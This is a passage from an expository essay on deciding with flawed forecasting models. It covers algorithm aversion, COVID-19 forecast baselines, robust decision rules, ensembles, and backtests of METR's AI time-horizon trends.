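People often prefer the expert anyway. Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor the formula's inventor knew of anyone who could do better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with more than 2,300 participants to test whether this is a general habit.

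In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. Another saw a statistical model's forecasts and the answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five points of the student's actual rank.

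The model was not good, missing by about 22 places on average, but the participants missed by about 27. They would have earned $1.78 with the model and $1.38 without it. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to choose it than those who had not. Their confidence in it was about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 in the other group. Seeing their own mistakes did not noticeably lower participants' confidence in themselves.

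The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model and a stranger, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who had watched both the model and a person make forecasts had seen the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

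These participants compared the model with perfection when they should have compared it with themselves. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. It also cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms for forecasting made fewer errors. That survey is weaker evidence, since well-run firms may be more likely to use algorithms.

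The finding of algorithm aversion does not show that critics of AI 2027 are wrong to reject it. Dietvorst and colleagues could call their participants mistaken only because they had measured the model and the people on the same task. Nobody has done that for AI 2027, so its critics may be right.

### Models that did worse than "no change"

From April 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths made by universities, companies and individuals. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks. One was a deliberately trivial baseline. Its central forecast for every week ahead was last week's deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes.

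Leaving out the baseline and the Hub's own ensemble, 17 of 26 models had less error than the baseline, which forecast "no change". One of the nine that did not was another very simple model. The worst model had more than three times the baseline's error. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had 39 per cent less error than the baseline.

Only 11 models beat the baseline when forecasting one week ahead, but 19 did at four weeks, presumably because deaths seldom change much in a week, so a forecast of no change is hard to improve on. All the models still became less accurate further ahead, and their four-week forecasts had about 76 per cent more error than their one-week forecasts. They also tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling, which was when hospitals most needed accurate forecasts.

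The stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Each model gave a range that was supposed to contain the true number 95 per cent of the time. Only the ensemble and one other model came within five percentage points of that, and for three models the range contained the true number about a third of the time.

This is evidence against the claim that any model is better than none. But the baseline, repeating last week's figure, is also a formula, so the result does not show that doctors' hunches would have done better. If anything, it is consistent with Dawes's view that a simple rule can beat an elaborate one. A health official in 2020 who picked one of the 26 models without knowing its record had roughly a one in three chance of getting one that did no better than the baseline.

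### How a model can leave its users worse off

In theory, a bad model should never hurt anyone who is free to ignore it, and Hughes (2025) makes this argument about banks in *To Model or Not to Model?*. He compares a bank whose lending staff rely on intuition with one whose staff also see a model's forecasts and can overrule them for a compelling reason. He thinks the second bank will always decide at least as well, provided the model is good and helps some of the time. Even sloppy models are usually better than nothing, in his view, unless somebody has rigged them to give a particular answer. He adds that regulators make banks document and test their models but ask much less of a bank that relies on intuition, which pushes banks towards that riskier choice.

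Hughes, who builds such models for a living, offers no data, and his argument assumes that people can tell when to overrule the model. In one of Meehl's studies, counsellors who knew a formula's prediction of a student's grades tended to predict grades slightly less accurately than the formula alone, because they overruled it in the wrong cases. When the model is poor, the opposite mistake, following it when it is wrong, is more dangerous.

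A flawed model can give false precision, because its answer is exact however weak its inputs are. This matters for forecasts such as Paul Samuelson's that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Suppose that one economy is half the size of another and that the larger grows by 3 per cent a year. The smaller catches up in 24 years if it grows by 6 per cent a year, but needs about 72 if it grows by 4 per cent. A modest error in one growth rate moves the date by decades, but a reader who sees only the date cannot know that. Growth rates also could not have shown that the Soviet Union would break up in 1991.

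Another is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. This does no harm if the number is better than what people would have guessed. In the same study of counsellors, those who predicted poorly did as well as the good predictors once they could use the formula's table. But people can anchor just as firmly on a bad number. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, associated public debt above 90 per cent of a country's yearly output with much slower growth, which gave politicians a specific limit to stay below. Readers could not have detected the spreadsheet error from the published figure, and even a correct average would not have shown whether debt slows growth or slow growth leads governments to borrow.

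Politicians who treated 90 per cent as a fact about national economies made the mistake that Thompson and Smith call living in "model-land". In this imaginary world, the model's assumptions hold, all its faults are known, and people check simulations only against other simulations. Statements about model-land can be correct, but it is a mistake to repeat them as statements about the real world. People often do so without noticing because they use the same words ("growth", "temperature", "consumption") for both.

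Thompson and Smith give the example of models that central banks used before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many had no financial sector, because the modellers assumed that markets were efficient. A banking collapse may therefore have been impossible in these models, and running them more often or with better numbers would not have revealed the danger. Thompson and Smith call an important event that a model cannot produce a "Big Surprise". Anyone who takes probabilities directly from such a model gives that event a probability of zero.

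Climate scientists have been better at allowing for their models' flaws. For its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had a range that contained the middle 90 per cent of its models' results for global temperature in 2100. The panel's scientists judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range, even though many of them had worked on the models. Thompson and Smith say that economists, by contrast, tend to present the ranges in their charts as real-world probabilities.

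### When to prefer the model

A flawed model should be preferred to unaided judgement by default if the task resembles the ones Meehl collected, with many similar cases, predictors known to raise or lower the outcome, and a decision that depends mainly on ranking the cases. An admissions office with such a task should use the formula even though it is often wrong. If somebody has recorded how accurate each method was, as the Forecast Hub did, the office can look up which did better instead of relying on the resemblance to Meehl's tasks.

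Judgement should do better than a model when someone knows a relevant fact that the model leaves out. If the driver hears on the radio that the bridge to the airport is closed, she should ignore her average speed. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often. Dawes points out that when a committee admits a student with a low score because of some special talent, it also rejects someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Grove and Meehl examined the eight studies in which experts did better and found no feature that would tell people when to trust the expert. So a fact used to overrule the model should be specific, and strong enough to change the answer for anyone who knew it.

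Whether a model does better than a simple alternative also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Thompson and Smith note that today's weather models are valuable for forecasting tomorrow and could in principle be run a year ahead. But a forecast for this date next year would be less informative than a record of past temperatures for the time of year.

With a one-off forecast, such as when AI will overtake human programmers, neither the model nor the expert has a track record. A forecaster can still test the parts that repeat, such as how well the model predicted AI's abilities six months ahead. For predictions further ahead than those tests cover, someone has to judge how far to trust the model and express that judgement in numbers, as the climate panel did. A forecaster who publishes the model's own uncertainty range unchanged is implicitly judging the model's structure to be perfect.

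## How can a decision make use of a flawed model?

People can misuse a flawed model by using it for a purpose it cannot serve, or by using it for a reasonable purpose but acting as if its output contained no error. The choice of purpose comes first, because some purposes hardly require the model to be accurate.

### Six uses for a bad model

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, called a model bad if data contradicted it, if it was grossly implausible in some respect, or if nobody had data to test it with. Hodges worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, and thought that most models of military combat were bad in at least one of these ways. He found six legitimate uses for them:

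1. Keeping the books. RAND wrote a program called DRIVE to schedule repairs for the US Air Force, and its displays showed where broken and usable parts were across the whole service. A manager could ignore the schedule and still benefit from the displays. A model that people care about may also lead them to record their data more carefully. But this defence covers only the data that go into a model. Its predictions still depend on its assumptions.
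2. Running part of an automatic system. DRIVE assumed that parts fail more predictably than they do, which decades of data contradicted. That doesn't matter if the repairs get done on time. The system needs a test on real repairs, though, because simulated failures from the same false model would be the easiest test it could face.
3. Arguing *a fortiori*, or "with stronger reason". Here the model is biased against a conclusion and supports it anyway.
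4. Prompting ideas. A surprising result can send someone off to learn about the world. Until they do, they have learned only what the model's assumptions imply.
5. Selling an idea. An architect's scale model shows investors what a building will look like, and nobody tries to live in it. A rough spreadsheet could similarly show the US Navy that it was trading transport against stocks of spare parts, but could not tell it how much a different balance would save.
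6. Training people. In some railway simulators, telegraph poles passing the side window seemed to flicker at certain speeds and distracted the trainees, so the designers replaced them with zebra stripes. The only test of such a model is whether trainees learn the right behaviour.

None of the six uses is prediction. Hodges warned that, in the fourth, a bad model still produces numbers, and people are tempted to treat them as more than suggestions. He imagined researchers printing briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, paying his fifteen-year-old nephew to fill them in, and discarding any chart they could not explain. He argued that the surviving charts would be as good a source of ideas as a combat model, and much cheaper, because combat modellers also kept changing their models until the output looked reasonable. The comparison is unfair to models whose parts have some evidence behind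 them, and Hodges allowed that combat models contained some real knowledge. But forecasters can use it to check their own work. If they would have rejected any surprising answer, readers learn little from the published one beyond what the forecasters already believed.

One of Hodges's colleagues objected that some decisions need a specific number, such as how many weapons each side should give up in an arms treaty, and that nobody would accept the number unless it came from a model. Hodges replied that using a model might be necessary to persuade people to accept the number, but that doing so hid the number's real source.

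### When a model's bias helps

The *a fortiori* argument is the only one of the six that gets a firm conclusion about the world out of a false model. Suppose that an air force can supply spare parts in two ways. It can forecast what each base will need and ship the parts in advance, or it can keep them in a central store and send them out when something breaks. An analyst compares the two in a model where failures are steadier than in real life. Forecasting leaves 12 aircraft grounded and the central store leaves 9. The argument then takes three steps:

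1. In the model, the central store does better.
2. Real failures are less predictable than the model's.
3. Unpredictable failures do more harm to a system that relies on forecasts, because it cannot adapt when they are wrong.

So the central store should outperform forecasting by even more in reality. The numbers are invented, but Hodges found this reasoning in RAND's work for the Air Force. If forecasting had done better in the model, the analyst could have concluded nothing, because the assumption of steady failures favored it. A colleague of his used similar reasoning to defend JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons always work as advertised. A weapon that does badly even in that simulation is not worth buying, but one that does well may still fail in a real battle.

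The third step is the hardest to establish. If the model's form is wrong, the analyst can't check the step by rerunning the model with different inputs, so the support has to come from elsewhere. In both of Hodges's examples, it came from common sense. He added that the argument gets harder to check as a model gets more complicated.

Treating a model's estimate as a bound also fails if the model has errors in both directions. titotal calculated that METR's plain trend would reach, in 2031, the lower of two thresholds that the AI 2027 forecasters had set for a superhuman programmer. The trend leaves out how much AI will speed up AI research, which would make the real date earlier, but it also leaves out whatever might slow progress down. In one of titotal's other curves, progress levels off and AI never reaches the threshold. So 2031 isn't a latest date unless we have some reason to think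 the speed-up is the larger omission.

### Adequate for which purpose?

Hodges judged each use by its own standard. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, developed this idea into a general account of adequacy for purpose, which has two kinds. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate for a type of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose each time. A planner wants the second kind, because a bad model can achieve its purpose once by luck.

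On Parker's account, whether a model is adequate depends jointly on what it represents, who uses it, how they use it, the circumstances and the goal. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether the sea will rise to dangerous levels in the next 48 hours. The model might be adequate in today's climate but not in a different one, or become inadequate if the forecasters had less information about the starting conditions. Even a very accurate set of equations can be inadequate for explaining something if its users can't follow them.

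A less detailed model is sometimes the better choice. Parker describes a Dutch team that had to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. The team needed a model that was roughly right about floods and droughts, fast enough to test many policies within a five-year programme, and clear enough for officials to use in exploring the options.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objected that this standard is too demanding. Nobody can show that climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a stated margin, so he proposed asking only whether their results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replied that this is still a judgement of adequacy, but for an easier purpose. When people can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she advised looking for a related purpose that it can be shown to serve. If they find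 none, she considered that an unfortunate fact about what they know rather than a problem with her account.

Parker's reply seems right, but using the model for an easier purpose may not help the person deciding much. Someone who wanted to know how likely a flood was, and learns only that it is possible, still can't tell whether a higher dyke is worth the money.

In 2015, an industry analyst's employer wanted an estimate of how large the market for carbon-fibre composites in cars would be in 2025. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The analyst persuaded the bosses that no estimate would help anyone make a decision, explained this at the start of the report, and published no number. Most of the report was a flowchart of ways the market might develop and how to respond to each, so readers could still use it to decide what to do as events unfolded.

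### How much error can a decision bear?

Most models are not as uninformative as that, and a decision often requires only a rough number. Suppose that a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. If p is the probability of the loss, doing nothing costs 100p on average, so the precaution is worthwhile when

100p > 10, or p > 10%

Suppose a model puts p at 30 per cent, and its users, after allowing for its known faults, think the true figure could be anywhere from 15 to 70 per cent. The estimate is poor, but users can still decide to take the precaution, because it is worth its cost at every value in the range. Now suppose another model gives 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 4 to 40. This range is narrower, but users can't decide from it, because the precaution would waste money at 4 per cent and be well worth its cost at 40.

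A model's accuracy is therefore often the wrong thing to ask about. Improving the first model would not help its users make this decision, but improving the second would help a lot if more work could move the whole range to one side of 10 per cent. The threshold can be wrong too. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and a range of 15 to 70 per cent no longer settles the decision.

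When a range includes the threshold, the person deciding needs a further rule. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes three common ones. The first averages over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely it is judged to be. The second picks the option with the best worst case. The third picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. The table applies these rules to the precaution. In each pair of numbers, the first is for taking it and the second is for doing nothing.

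| Rule | p between 4% and 40% | p between 1% and 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost, if all values are equally likely | Take it (10 against 22) | Do nothing (10 against 6.5) |
| Lowest worst-case cost | Take it (10 against 40) | Take it (10 against 12) |
| Lowest maximum regret | Take it (6 against 30) | Do nothing (9 against 2) |

With the range of 4 to 40 per cent, the precaution is the better choice under all three rules, because missing a likely disaster is far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. With the lower range, the rules lead to different choices. Manski says no rule is clearly the best, so the choice among them depends partly on how cautious the person wants to be.

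### Possibilities outside the model

These rules are only as good as the range they use, and people often take the range from the model itself. The economist Manski criticises a common practice he calls as-if optimisation. Researchers fit a model and report their best estimate, and a planner then does whatever would be best if that estimate were exactly right. Economists often defend this by proving that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the model is correct.

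Manski distinguishes the model space, which contains the possibilities that the model allows, from the state space, which contains everything that the planner believes could be true. He argues that planners should judge a decision rule by how well it does across the whole state space. Suppose that p stays between 3 and 8 per cent under every setting of a model. Within the model, doing nothing is always right. But the planner may know of some danger that the model omits, and think that p could be as high as 40 per cent. Doing nothing could then turn out 30 worse than taking the precaution, while taking the precaution could turn out at most 7 worse than doing nothing. A planner who wants to limit regret should therefore take the precaution.

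The same approach can show that a standard procedure leads to poor decisions. After a medical trial, researchers usually call a new treatment better only if a statistical test rejects the idea that it is no better than the old one. Manski and his colleague Aleksey Tetenov compared this rule with simply choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. They calculated how much patients could lose under each rule across a grid of possible success rates for the two treatments. At every sample size and design they tried, the simple rule came much closer to the best possible result. The usual tests limit the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment without accounting for how much patients lose when doctors wrongly reject one.

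Manski admits the calculations can be very hard when there are many possible states. His method also can't protect planners from possibilities they haven't thought of, since the state space contains only what they believe could happen. But it does stop them from ignoring known dangers that the model leaves out.

### The worst case near the model

Another approach starts with the model but allows that it may be somewhat wrong. Engineers developed the idea for controlling machines, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. They wanted decision rules that work well for every model close to the one they were using. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) derives the method for statisticians.

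Suppose the model gives outcome i a probability of m_i, and an action leads to a loss of L_i if that outcome happens. Under the model, the action's expected loss is the sum of m_i · L_i over all outcomes.

First, it measures how far any other set of probabilities, p_i, is from the model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum of p_i · ln(p_i / m_i)

This is zero if the two sets are the same and grows as they move apart.

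Second, the user sets a limit, C, on how far from the truth the model might be.

Third, the method finds the worst case, which is the set of probabilities within that limit that gives the largest expected loss. Moving probability towards the costly outcomes raises the expected loss but uses up distance. At the worst case, no further shift can raise the loss without exceeding the limit. For that to be true, the quantity

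L_i − (1/t) · ln(p_i / m_i)

must be the same for every outcome, where t is a positive number that depends on C. Rearranging gives

p_i = m_i · e^(t·L_i) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the worst case keeps the model's probabilities but increases each one according to how costly the outcome is, and then rescales them. A larger C means a larger t and a stronger tilt towards disaster.

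Finally, the user does this for every available action and picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

Suppose the model in the precaution example puts p at 6 per cent. If the model is right, doing nothing has an expected cost of 6, which is less than the 10 that the precaution costs whatever p is. Doing nothing becomes the worse choice once p passes 10 per cent, where D is about 0.012. Anyone who sets C above 0.012 should therefore take the precaution.

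It is hard to know whether 0.012 is a lot, and Watson and Holmes say that choosing the limit is still an open problem. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, suggest looking at how easily the two sets of probabilities could be told apart using data. An analyst who had records of 50 similar cases and picked whichever of 6 and 10 per cent fitted them better would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Records like these can't rule out a probability of 10 per cent, so a planner who skips the precaution is trusting the model further than the data justify.

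The worst case can also mislead. Watson and Holmes tried the method on an invented decision about whether to pay for a vaccine or continue treating patients as they fell ill. Treatment had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses varied more. Allowing for even a tiny error in the model made the vaccine the better choice. But when they varied the model at random instead of looking for the worst variation, treatment was still more likely to be best. So a particular kind of error would change the decision, but most errors would not. Which result matters more depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do.

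The limit can be too loose or too tight. With no limit, the method puts all the probability on the worst possible outcome and ignores the evidence. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that people who allow for too many kinds of error may find little of value to say about the decision. Manski worries that researchers often start with strong assumptions, relax them only modestly, and seldom say whether the resulting set of models covers everything they think possible.

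No choice of the limit C helps when the model gives an outcome a probability of zero, because the formula multiplies that probability and the result is still zero. A banking collapse therefore remains impossible in a model without banks. The method protects against wrong probabilities for outcomes that the model includes, but not against what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise. To prepare for one, planners still need Manski's list of everything they believe could happen.

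Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend the method to people who have several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. Instead of a fixed limit, they use a penalty. In terms of losses, the simplest version of their rule scores each action by the largest value, over all sets of probabilities, of

expected loss − λ · (distance from the nearest model)

and picks the action with the lowest score. A small λ makes it cheap to move away from the models, so it represents a strong fear that none of them is right.

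Suppose p is 5 per cent in one model and 8 per cent in another. Someone who is sure that one of the models is correct, but doesn't know which, faces a worst case of 8 and does nothing. If λ is 1,000, the score for doing nothing is about 8.4, so the decision stays the same. If λ is 100, the score is about 12.9, and the precaution is better.

The rule therefore separates uncertainty about which model is right from doubt that any of them is. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes the two worries by what people expect from more evidence. People with only the first worry believe their set of models would eventually prove adequate, while those with the second think it might not, however much they learned. Most AI forecasters probably have the second worry, so more data on the same curves may not reassure them much.

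### Several models at once

The simplest way to use an ensemble, or set, of different models is to check whether they all support the same decision. If six very different models all give a probability of the loss above 10 per cent, the planner can take the precaution without deciding which model is best.

Agreement between models means less if they share assumptions. titotal's six curves look very different, but most assume that current trends will continue, that superhuman programming is achievable soon, and that METR's time horizons are a good measure of progress. If METR's measure misses something that programmers need, all the curves could be wrong together.

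When models disagree, people often average their predictions, and the result depends on the weights. Three of titotal's six curves from June 2025 reach the lower threshold for a superhuman programmer by the end of 2027. Equal weights would have given a 50 per cent chance of that, while a sceptic who gave those three curves 5 per cent each would have got 15 per cent. titotal did not think the curves were equally likely, and the data could not determine the weights, since all six curves arguably fitted the data. Averaging the dates would not have worked, because one curve never reaches the threshold.

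The ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts was much more useful than this, partly because the Forecast Hub could check its models against new deaths every week. Timeline models have no such record, so an ensemble of them mainly shows how far apart defensible forecasts can be. Comparing that range with the threshold can still help, because it reflects the uncertainty better than any one model does. A model can also be left out of an ensemble for one purpose and kept for others, as climate scientists sometimes do.

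### One probability or a range?

People who have a range of probabilities still disagree about whether to reduce it to one number. Anthony DiGiovanni kept the range because he thought the evidence about AI was so ambiguous that any exact figure would be arbitrary. On this view, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the range. He thought the ranges would be narrow for everyday matters, so the rule would not stop anyone from running their life.

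Ryan Greenblatt argued that acting on a best estimate works better in practice, if people allow for errors in their models and are especially careful about actions that could do great harm. This was only part of his case. He also thought that an ideal reasoner would maximise expected value using exact probabilities. DiGiovanni replied that principles for forming beliefs should not be justified by how well they perform.

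DiGiovanni and Greenblatt would agree on many decisions, because their choices can differ only when the range includes the threshold for taking the precaution. If the threshold is 10 per cent and the range is 15 to 70 per cent, both would take the precaution. If the range is 4 to 40 per cent, DiGiovanni's rule permits either choice, while Greenblatt would take the precaution if his best estimate was above 10 per cent.

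Each approach also has a technical weakness. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that when data can't settle a question, an answer based on a single set of starting probabilities can depend heavily on which set is chosen. But with many sets, the best plan before the data arrive may differ from the best choice afterwards, because the starting probabilities that are worst for the whole plan need not be the worst once a particular result is in. A single set avoids this inconsistency. For a public forecast, a range with a best estimate inside it seems most useful. Readers can see from the range whether their decision is settled, and those who must choose anyway can use the best estimate.

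Lifland thought it hard to choose the robust plans that titotal recommended without at least a rough idea of how likely the various outcomes are. In the precaution example, if p could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, taking the precaution might waste 10 and doing nothing might waste 90, so the precaution looks robust. But the same reasoning applies to any imaginable disaster. Precautions against fifty of them would cost 500. A planner with a budget of 100 could afford only ten, and would have to choose them by judging which disasters are more likely.

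To act on Lifland's point, the planner needs only to sort the disasters roughly, and for each one, "probably above 10 per cent" may be enough. This does not require the exact yearly forecasts that titotal refused to make.

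## How can a model's errors be found?

People who use a flawed model know that it is wrong somewhere, but they may not know which errors are large enough to matter. They can follow Box's advice to be alert to what is importantly wrong only if they can find those errors. Most people start by checking whether the model fits the data it came from, but a model can fit that data perfectly and still be useless for forecasting.

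### Four points and two curves

Suppose a forecaster has four measurements, taken one step apart: 1, 2, 4 and 8. They look like doubling, and the curve 2ⁿ passes through all of them, where n is the number of steps since the first point. So does this cubic:

(n³ + 5n + 6) / 6

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
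| Cubic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 26 | 64 | 176 |

Both curves fit the data exactly, but by step 10 one forecast is almost six times the other. A fifth measurement might not distinguish between them, because the curves give 16 and 15 at step 4, and a measurement that could be off by 10 per cent would be compatible with either.

The cubic arises naturally as the largest number of pieces that n straight cuts can make from a cake. It is the right curve to extrapolate if the numbers count pieces of cake, but the doubling curve is right if they count bacteria that each split in two at every step, for as long as the food lasts. The data are the same in both cases, so only knowledge of the process can justify the extrapolation. Even a longer run of agreement doesn't guarantee that a pattern will continue. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible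 number of regions doubles with each added point through 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the sixth point brings it to 31 instead of 32.

Still, the doubling curve's exact fit is more impressive than the cubic's. A cubic has four adjustable numbers, so some cubic will pass through any four points at different steps. An exponential curve, such as the doubling curve, has only two, a starting value and a growth rate, so it could not have fit most sets of four points. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, borrow a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and call a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error that was there. The doubling curve passed the more severe test even though it is the wrong curve for cake.

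### Data the model has not seen

A backtest is usually a stricter test than a check of fit. The forecaster sets aside some of the data, fits the model to the rest, and scores its predictions against the data set aside.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used this method on METR's measurements of AI. METR times software engineers on 228 tasks and estimates how long a task each AI can complete with a 50% chance of success. The standard formula assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs. They split the data into five parts and predicted each part using both formulas, fitted to the other four parts.

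The flexible curve predicted the held-out results better. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, although some take people much longer than others. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The straight line had a structural error, because no slope could have produced the flat stretch.

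Backtests can also expose needless complexity. METR's researchers had already tried flexible curves, but they used a separate curve for each AI, and these predicted no better than the straight line. The fit alone would not have revealed this, because a more flexible curve can match the existing data at least as closely.

The hidden data have to resemble the cases that the model will face in use. METR's tasks come in 79 families, and an AI tends to do similarly well on related tasks, so fitting a model to one task and testing it on a close relative would be too easy a test. Anyone forecasting future years should hide the most recent ones, since hiding years at random mainly tests how well the model fills gaps. Even then, a wrong model can pass. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a forecaster hides the 8 and fits curves to the rest. Doubling predicts the 8 exactly, while the quadratic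 through the other three points gives 7. But if the numbers are the most pieces that 0, 1, 2 and 3 straight cuts can make of a cake, doubling is too high by 1 at four cuts and by 848 at ten.

The score from a backtest means little until the forecaster compares it with a baseline's. The usual measure is

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. Against a baseline that predicts "no change", the COVID-19 ensemble had a skill of 0.39, and the worst of the individual models scored below −2.

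The result depends on the baseline, and "no change" is too easy to beat when a quantity has been growing steadily. Suppose a quantity rises from 4 to 16, and a model had predicted 10. The model's skill is 0.5 against "no change", which misses by 12. But if continuing the recent trend would have given 14, the model's skill against that baseline is −2.

### Forecasts registered in advance

Even an honest forecaster can't fully set aside what they know about the past, and may have dropped several models that didn't match it before choosing this one. Registering a forecast avoids this problem. The forecaster publishes a prediction, its due date and the exact evidence that will settle it, and someone scores it afterwards.

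The scoring rule should be what statisticians call proper, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by stating a probability they don't believe. One common proper rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain it will happen. Nguyen and Fithian used a set of proper rules in their backtests.

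Comparing forecasts with what later happens is the cleanest way to test them, but it is slow, and a few results prove little. Suppose a model gives ranges that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time but contain it only 70 per cent of the time. If the test requires at least 8 of 10 ranges to contain the truth, this overconfident model still passes 38 per cent of the time. If it requires at least 41 of 50, the model passes only 4 per cent of the time. A model that makes one forecast a year would need 50 years to produce enough forecasts for the second test.

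### Simulated data against real data

A statistical model describes how the data could have come about, so it can also generate imitation data. If the imitations don't look like the real thing, something is wrong with the model. Gelman and Shalizi recommend a version called a posterior predictive check:

1. Fit the model, which gives a range of plausible values for its parameters.
2. Draw one set of values from that range and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
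3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose some feature of the data, and see whether its real value is typical of the simulations.

Whether a comparison of simulated and real data reveals an error depends on which feature is compared. Suppose the driver has made ten trips to the airport at eight in the morning, taking about 90 minutes each, and ten at eleven, taking about 45. She fits a single speed to all of them and treats the variation as random. The average simulated trip will last about as long as the average real one, so comparing the averages won't reveal the error. But if she compares the early trips with the late ones, she will find that the real trips differ by about 45 minutes and that almost no simulation shows a gap that large. Gelman and Shalizi advise modellers to start from the error that would spoil their conclusions and choose a feature that would reveal it.

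Gelman and his colleagues found an error of this kind in their own model of American voting. They had assumed that some states leaned more Republican than others, but that income affected votes equally in every state. When they plotted the fitted curves against survey responses, the two did not match. Letting the effect of income vary by state improved the fit and showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups, but the improved model failed and they had to extend it again.

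This method doesn't need a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century physicists could tell that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

Statisticians disagree about how often these checks catch real errors, partly because the modeller uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. With enough data, though, a check can detect some departure from any model, which tells the modeller nothing new when the model is already known to be false. The modeller needs to learn the size and pattern of the error. Because the simulated data cover only the same range as the real data, passing a check provides no evidence about step 10.

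### Rival curves on real data

METR's data on AI raise the same problem as the four points. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its exponential curve fitted almost perfectly. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's results for 15 leading AIs with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The S-shaped curve is steepest in June 2025, so if it is right, growth had already begun to slow.

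The gap between 27 and 340 isn't decisive, because the S-curve had an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues held out no data. They also chose their curve to minimise squared errors in the time horizons themselves, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms. Squared errors in the raw horizons depend mostly on the few largest ones. Their own results suggest that the choice of what to fit matters a lot. They tried a second exponential model that was flexible enough to reproduce METR's curve almost exactly, yet its squared error was 2,875, presumably because they had fitted it to the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks.

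Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was not rigorous. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and they accepted that the data alone could not rule out either curve. Later data could rule one out, because an S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. If the S-curve were right, time horizons should never have passed twice its value for June 2025. METR kept adding to its plot until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the growth in it as exponential. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, horizons would have roughly tripled in the 11 months after June 2025, which counts heavily against the simple S-curve.

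This counts less against the other model that Ge and colleagues proposed, which multiplies one S-curve for an AI's basic abilities by another for its reasoning. They estimate that the reasoning curve is steepest in June 2026. In that model, growth can look exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and a curve can't show when the next one will come. Fitting rival curves is a good way to find out how many different forecasts fit the data, but it covers only the curves that somebody thought to try.

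### Tests that need no new data

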